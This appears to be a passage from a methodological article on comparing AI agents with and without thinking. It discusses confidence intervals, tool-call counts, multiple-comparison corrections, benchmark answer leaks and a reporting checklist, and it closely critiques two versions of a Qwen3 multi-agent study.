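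Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model search the logs for unusual behaviour. In eight cases, agents doing web research tasks found the benchmark's answer online, either in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. The agents didn't always use the answer, and in two of the three examples printed in the 2026 conference version of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the agent carried on without it. A worse leak turned up in a harness for simulated airline customer service, whose prompt contained examples from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discarded those results after spending about $1,000 on them. Repeated runs and significance tests wouldn't have caught this leak, because it would have inflated the scores equally in every run.

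### Comparing call counts

The thinking setting also affects the number of tool calls, so that number needs a confidence interval, just as accuracy does. McNemar's test doesn't apply to counts because it requires outcomes with only two possible values. Standard formulas based on the mean are also unreliable when counts are as skewed as agents' counts often are.

In the earlier example of ten tasks, both settings averaged five calls, but one non-thinking attempt made 30. Resampling those ten tasks with replacement leaves that attempt out about 35% of the time, and the non-thinking mean is then around 2.2. When resampling includes it twice, the mean is around 7.8. Ten tasks therefore give almost no information about the average number of calls. The median is the better main figure, although the mean still matters for estimating costs.

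An evaluator can subtract one setting's median from the other's or take the median of the task-by-task changes, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose an agent makes 2, 5 and 9 calls on three tasks with thinking on, and 5, 9 and 2 on the same tasks with it off. Both medians are 5, so the first method gives a difference of 0. But turning thinking off changes the counts by +3, +4 and −7, so the second method gives +3. The second method is usually more informative here because it measures the change on a typical task. The evaluator should choose one method in advance and compute its confidence interval by resampling whole tasks.

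*evalci* includes a test that works with counts and gives a p-value. If thinking made no difference, the labels "on" and "off" would be interchangeable on every task. The program therefore swaps them at random many times, recalculates the average difference each time, and counts how often that difference is at least as large as the observed one. With twelve tasks or fewer, it can try every combination of swaps.

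### Picking the best of many configurations

Reporting the best of many settings exaggerates that setting's accuracy. Suppose ten configurations are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance, with the standard deviation of 1.5 points that was typical of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 2.3 points above the true value. Even if thinking has no effect, an evaluator who tries five effort levels and compares the best one with a single non-thinking run will measure an average advantage of about 1.7 points for thinking. This false advantage is larger on smaller benchmarks, where scores vary more.

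The simplest protection against mistaking chance for a real difference is to choose the setting on one group of tasks and measure the difference on another. If there are too few tasks to split, the evaluator should report every comparison and correct the p-values for the number of comparisons. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match.

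*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), which compares models that decide what kind of doctor a patient needs, shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can matter. Gemini was right and Grok wrong on 17 cases, and the reverse was true on 6, which gives a p-value of 0.035. Because this was the second smallest of four p-values, the correction multiplies it by three, to 0.104. The uncorrected bootstrap interval for the same difference excluded zero, so using intervals instead of p-values doesn't remove the need for correction.

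Corrections for multiple testing only work if they include every test the evaluator ran. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, the researchers wrote down 28 of their 40 tests before collecting the main results and labelled the other 12 exploratory. Someone comparing thinking settings can similarly name one pair of settings, one accuracy measure and one set of limits as the main comparison before the first run.

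## What to report, and a published comparison checked against the list

A published report should begin with the main comparison that the evaluator named before the first run. Two accuracy figures alone are consistent with too many explanations, so this table lists what else a reader needs and why.

| Item | What to report | Why it matters | Minimum set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Total or direct effect, main accuracy measure, and when the evaluator chose them | The same two runs can answer one question and not another | Yes |
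| Model and thinking setting | Exact model version, provider and run dates; thinking and effort fields as sent | Defaults differ, and a request with thinking off can still have high effort | Yes |
| Where thinking is active | Setting of the main model, each sub-agent and any planning tool | A non-thinking agent may pass work to a model that thinks | Yes |
| Harness, tools and prompts | Code version, tool descriptions, call format and full prompts | Changing the harness can move scores as much as thinking does | Yes |
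| Caps | Every limit, the share of attempts it stopped under each setting, and how those attempts scored | A cap that stops one run more often can create or hide a gap | Yes |
| Tool calls | Call rate, median, mean and 90th percentile by setting and type of tool; failed and repeated calls | An average hides attempts with no calls and attempts with far too many | Yes |
| Tokens, cost and time | Input, cached and output tokens; prices and their date; waiting time | A run with fewer calls can still cost more | Yes |
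| Accuracy difference | Tasks solved under only one setting, in each direction; difference with a 95% interval | On small benchmarks, chance can produce a gap of several points | Yes |
| Controls | Runs without tools, with tool reports supplied, or with exchanged search results | The main comparison alone gives only the total effect | No |
| Leak checks | How often the agent found the benchmark's answers under each setting, and the scores with the leaks closed | An agent that searches more has more chances to find them | If the agent can reach the internet |
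| Logs | Requests, calls, tool results and scores for every attempt | Readers can check the other items themselves | Results for each task only |

The minimum set requires no attempts beyond those in the main comparison, and a good harness already records nearly all of it. An evaluator who can run only one control should usually choose the two runs without tools, because they need no new software.

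A report that gives only the minimum can be short. In the invented comparison of 200 tasks, the agent solved 24 tasks only with thinking on and 16 only with it off, a difference of 4 points with an interval from −2.2 to 10.2. Suppose it called a tool on 80% of tasks with thinking on and 95% with it off, and the median number of calls was three with thinking on and seven with it off. Suppose too that a cap of 60 calls stopped no attempts with thinking on and three with it off. Readers can see that the cap hardly matters, because even if all three of those attempts had succeeded, thinking's lead would only have fallen from eight tasks to five.

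### How the list compares with other guidance

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski end their study of question wording with four recommendations for people who compare models with and without tools. Two overlap with the table. One is to run the control that puts the tool's report in the prompt, and the other is to report the call format, rejected and repeated calls, and attempts that ran out of budget. On the financial tables, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's attempts that ran out of budget fell from 61% to 8% when the researchers replaced their plain-text call format with the model's own.

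They also recommend checking how the scoring program reads an answer, which here means checking that it reads answers the same way with thinking on and off. Their remaining recommendation, which goes beyond the table, is to repeat every comparison under several wordings of the question and report accuracy, the gap between models and the call rate for each wording.

Even five wordings can understate how much the gaps vary. When the researchers added five more for three of the models, the range of the gaps on molecule questions grew by a median factor of 2.88 with tools, but only 1.12 when the models answered directly. Testing ten wordings under two thinking settings would take 20 runs, which is too many for most evaluators. Trying a second wording on a sample of tasks is a reasonable compromise, since it could reveal a gap that depends on one phrase. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also warn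 that two equal call rates may come from calls on different questions, so the results for each task should include the tool calls made on it.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the general items well but has less on tools. The network is a group of government institutes with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* recommends reporting reasoning effort alongside results and recording the model version, provider, code version and settings. It also recommends several trials per question, uncertainty estimates, full logs and checks for cheating. It puts agent evaluations out of scope, although many of its practices apply to them, and has no item for call counts or for how often a cap stopped an attempt.

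A distinction from that document applies to the row on prompts. Scoring should always be the same for everything an evaluator compares, but prompts can differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. If an evaluator wrote the prompt while testing an agent with thinking on, the non-thinking run may start at a disadvantage. The evaluator can use one prompt for both settings or tune one for each, but should report which, and do any tuning on tasks outside the main comparison.

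In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide that covers agents as well as models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. On reporting, the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). On a separate page about cheating, NIST advises evaluators to review transcripts, close loopholes and set standard rules about what an agent may do.

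The Princeton researchers want the guide to require repeated runs. They ran each task five times and recommend reporting how much the results vary on each task, so readers can distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Adding tasks usually takes priority over adding runs when comparing average accuracy, but someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs to know how consistent it is.

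Published papers often omit even basic items. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) is a small audit of papers that introduce benchmarks, eight of them for agents. It reports that none of the eight gave the cost of running the models or fully specified its harness. Seven described the harness and tools in some form but didn't identify the exact software environment. The audit recommends publishing a digest, a short code that is computed from the environment's files and changes if any of them change.

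Following an established checklist might not fix this. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which evaluates agents that summarise clinical evidence, maps its report onto two checklists, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART. Neither has an item for the harness, so the paper describes its harness, tools and budgets separately.

### The January version of the Qwen3 study

The study of Qwen3 agents by Żywot and colleagues is worth checking against the list because its two versions have opposite results for tool calls. The first version, from January 2026, tested models of several sizes on the 165 GAIA questions with thinking on and off. Thinking increased the total number of tool calls at every size.

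The effect of thinking on accuracy seemed to depend on model size. The 32B model solved 42 questions (25.45%) with thinking off and 38 (23.03%) with it on, while the 8B model solved 17 (10.30%) with it off and 27 (16.36%) with it on. These results don't necessarily mean that thinking helps small models and hurts large ones.

The samples are too small to establish an effect for either model or a difference between them. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a rough 95% interval from −11.7 to 6.8 points for the 32B model and from −1.2 to 13.4 for the 8B model. The two effects differ by 8.5 points, with a margin of about 12 points either way.

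These intervals are probably too wide, because both runs attempted the same questions. A paired test could make the 8B result convincing. Its net gain of ten questions would be significant at the 5% level by the exact McNemar test if the model, with thinking on, failed no more than five of the 17 questions it had solved with thinking off. The totals don't show how many of those 17 it failed.

The cap makes the 32B result even harder to interpret. When an attempt reached 15 calls, the harness stopped it, recorded the opening marker of a tool call as its answer, and scored it as wrong. Thinking increased the number of calls, so it probably also made more attempts reach the cap, but the January version doesn't report how many did. Suppose five of the capped attempts with thinking on would have been correct if the model had been able to answer, and none of those with thinking off would have.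 The 32B model would then have solved 43 questions with thinking on and 42 with it off.

In two of the January cases, thinking changed tool use in opposite directions. On a question about cell towers, the model with thinking on skipped the code tool and tried to work out the answer itself. On a question about a photograph in the Whitney Museum's collection, it searched 15 times with thinking on and three times with it off. Those 12 extra searches would offset one skipped call on each of 12 other questions. Thinking could therefore have reduced the calls on most questions and still raised the total, so the list includes a median and a 90th percentile.

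### The revised version, one benchmark at a time

The revised version uses a different harness and different tools. An orchestrator model plans the work and gives tasks to three sub-agents, which search the web, run Python and read files. Żywot and colleagues also added four benchmarks: the set of 60 AIME problems; GPQA, which has 198 graduate-level science questions; 200 questions from MuSiQue, which requires an agent to combine facts from several documents; and 200 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions.

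This table compares the 8B system with thinking on and off in the main model, with thinking off in the sub-agents in both cases. The numbers of correct answers are calculated from the published percentages, and the intervals again don't account for the pairing.

| Benchmark | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on | Change in points (rough 95% interval) | Total tool calls, off to on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
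| GAIA | 21 of 165 | 38 of 165 | +10.3 (2.1 to 18.5) | 447 to about 180 |
| GPQA | 84 of 198 | 116 of 198 | +16.2 (6.4 to 25.9) | 72 to 5 |
| AIME | 12 of 60 | 33 of 60 | +35.0 (18.8 to 51.2) | Fell to 0 |
| MuSiQue | 22 of 200 | 28 of 200 | +3.0 (−3.5 to 9.5) | About 259 to 329 in every configuration |
| HLE | 9 of 200 | 8 of 200 | −0.5 (−4.5 to 3.5) | No figure in the text |

The often-quoted fall from 2.7 to 1.1 calls per question seems to apply only to GAIA. The text gives 447 GAIA calls with thinking off, which is 2.7 per question over 165 questions. At 1.1 per question, the run with thinking on would have made about 180 calls.

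On AIME, the thinking system made no tool calls, so tool results can't explain its 33 correct answers. The plain 8B model, with neither tools nor thinking, solved 11 problems, about the same as the 12 that the non-thinking system solved, so avoiding harmful calls probably doesn't explain the thinking system's higher score either.

The AIME gain must therefore have come from reasoning, with some help from the harness. Without its structured memory, the thinking system solved only 22 problems, the same as the thinking model without tools, so the memory seems to have added the other 11. With no tool results to store, the memory would have held little except the model's analysis from the planning step. The system may have benefited simply from going over each problem twice.

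GPQA looks similar. Five calls can have provided information on at most five questions, but the system gained 32. Making fewer calls may have helped a little, because the non-thinking model solved 89 questions without tools but only 84 in the system with sub-agents.

On MuSiQue, the system kept searching when thinking was on, and its accuracy rose from 11% to 14%, which could easily be chance. Removing web search from the thinking system made a much larger difference, reducing the number of questions it solved from 28 to 8.

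The GAIA result is harder to explain, because thinking could have improved either the information the system found or how it used that information. With thinking on, removing web search cut the score from 38 to 22, about what the full system scored with thinking off. The thinking system evidently needed its search results, even though it made far fewer calls than the system with thinking off.

Two cases from the appendix suggest that both explanations are partly right. In one, thinking led to better information, although the system made one search under each setting. The question was which two-word type of model appeared in two studies of customer retention. With thinking on, the system recalled what one of the researchers was known for, wrote a more specific query and found "beta geometric". With thinking off, it took the first plausible term from a general overview.

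Another question is which shop in a spreadsheet has the lowest revenue relative to its rent. The system made the same tool calls under both settings, reading the file twice in each. It planned the calculation and answered correctly with thinking on but gave no answer with thinking off, so thinking improved how it used the data.

The turn limit could also have contributed to the 17-question gain. It ended the non-thinking attempt with the nonexistent video tool, and it may have ended other GAIA attempts too. Without a count of those attempts, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from the limit. Exchanging recorded search results between the settings would help separate the remaining explanations.

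### What the two versions leave out

Neither version gives intervals, repeated runs or the number of attempts that a cap stopped. The revised version compares with the full list as follows.

| Item | In the revised version |
|---|---|
| Question asked | Clear: how thinking at each level of the system affects performance |
| Model and thinking setting | Model sizes, but no limit on thinking tokens and no sampling settings |
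| Where thinking is active | Complete, with four combinations of main model and sub-agents |
| Harness, tools and prompts | Good description of the components, but no full prompts or name for the search engine |
| Caps | A turn limit in one case study, but no count of stopped attempts |
| Tool calls | Totals by benchmark and tool, but no call rate or spread across questions |
| Tokens, cost and time | Average tokens, time for each benchmark and type of hardware, but no prices |
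| Accuracy difference | Accuracies only |
| Controls | Runs without tools under both settings; removal of single components with thinking on only |
| Leak checks | None |
| Logs | Selected cases |

The missing leak check matters most for GAIA, because the answers to its validation questions are public and the agent could search the web. AIME solutions are long, so the missing limit on thinking tokens matters most there.

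Żywot and colleagues give a better description of where thinking was active than most such work does. Their time figures are also better than most, and are detailed enough to show a problem with one of the paper's claims. They write that thinking in the main model added only 0.6 seconds per question because it saved steps. That figure is an average over all five benchmarks, but the fall in calls they cite alongside it is apparently from GAIA, where the average time rose from 9.5 to 14.9 seconds. Thinking also made the system slower on GPQA and AIME, but faster on MuSiQue and HLE.

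The text and the results disagree in two other places. The researchers write that thinking without tools helped on all benchmarks, but the 8B model's score on HLE fell from six correct answers to three. They also write that turning thinking on only in the sub-agents made GAIA performance worse, but correct answers rose from 21 to 26. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so it is safest to conclude that these runs show no clear effect.

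The conclusion also warns that too much reasoning can cause "tool-call thrashing". That term fits the 15 museum searches in the January version well, but the revised version doesn't list excessive searching among the harms of thinking. The harms it lists are skipping a required tool, writing a search query only to confirm a guess, and deciding that a document is inaccessible without trying to open it.

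The researchers report no repeated runs, but some of their configurations amount to repeats. When the main model had thinking on, it never used its sub-agents on AIME, so turning on the sub-agents' thinking should have made no difference, and the score was 55.0% both times. The GPQA score, with only five calls, was also the same in both configurations. This suggests that the model's output was nearly deterministic.

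Removing the web searcher or the coder from the thinking system raised its AIME score from 33 correct answers to 35 or 36, even though the system had made no tool calls on AIME. Removing a sub-agent presumably shortens the list of tools in the prompt, which may have changed a few answers. Changes of 3 to 5 points on AIME are therefore weak evidence about any component of this system.

### Which conclusions hold up

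The best-supported finding is that thinking in the main model improved the revised 8B system on AIME and GPQA, and that tool results didn't cause the improvement. Even without the results for each question, the totals limit how uncertain the comparison can be. If the two runs had solved as few of the same questions as the totals allow, the exact McNemar test would still give p-values of about 0.003 for AIME, 0.03 for GPQA and 0.04 for GAIA. Only AIME would then remain significant after correcting for testing five benchmarks. But in that worst case, the two GPQA runs would share only two correct answers and the GAIA runs would share none, which is very unlikely. The GPQA and GAIA gains are therefore probably real too, though of those two, only the GPQA gain clearly came from reasoning instead of tools.

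These gains may differ in size on other systems. On AIME, half of the 22-problem advantage over the plain 8B model disappeared without the memory, so the same model in another harness could gain much less from thinking.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that thinking in sub-agents has little or no benefit. With thinking off in the main model, turning it on in the sub-agents added five correct answers on GAIA, three on AIME and six on MuSiQue, and lost one on GPQA and two on HLE. None of these changes is clearly different from zero, but an improvement of several points would also fit the results. The increase in average time per question, from 7.9 to 14.0 seconds, is much clearer.

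In the revised system, thinking clearly reduced tool calls on GAIA, GPQA and AIME, but in the January version it increased them at every model size. The reductions therefore don't establish a general effect of thinking, or even of thinking in Qwen3. Both results may be correct for their own systems. The harness and the tools both changed between the versions, so the published results can't show which change reversed the effect, or whether several changes together did. Finding out would require changing one thing at a time and running both thinking settings after each change.

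Anyone who cites the study should therefore name the version. The abstract in the ICLR conference listing for Żywot and colleagues mentions only GAIA-style tasks and describes small multi-agent systems as "consistently" better than much larger single agents. The abstract of the five-benchmark version uses the weaker "can" instead. In that version's GAIA results, the 8B system and a 32B model that used tools directly tied at 38 correct answers, both with thinking on.

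If the researchers kept their logs, they could answer several of the open questions without another run by publishing one row for each question and configuration, with the result, the number of calls of each type and whether the attempt reached a limit. Readers could then compute paired intervals to replace the rough ones, and check whether a few attempts with very many calls caused the January increase. They could also count how many of the 17 extra GAIA answers came from questions on which the non-thinking system had run out of turns.
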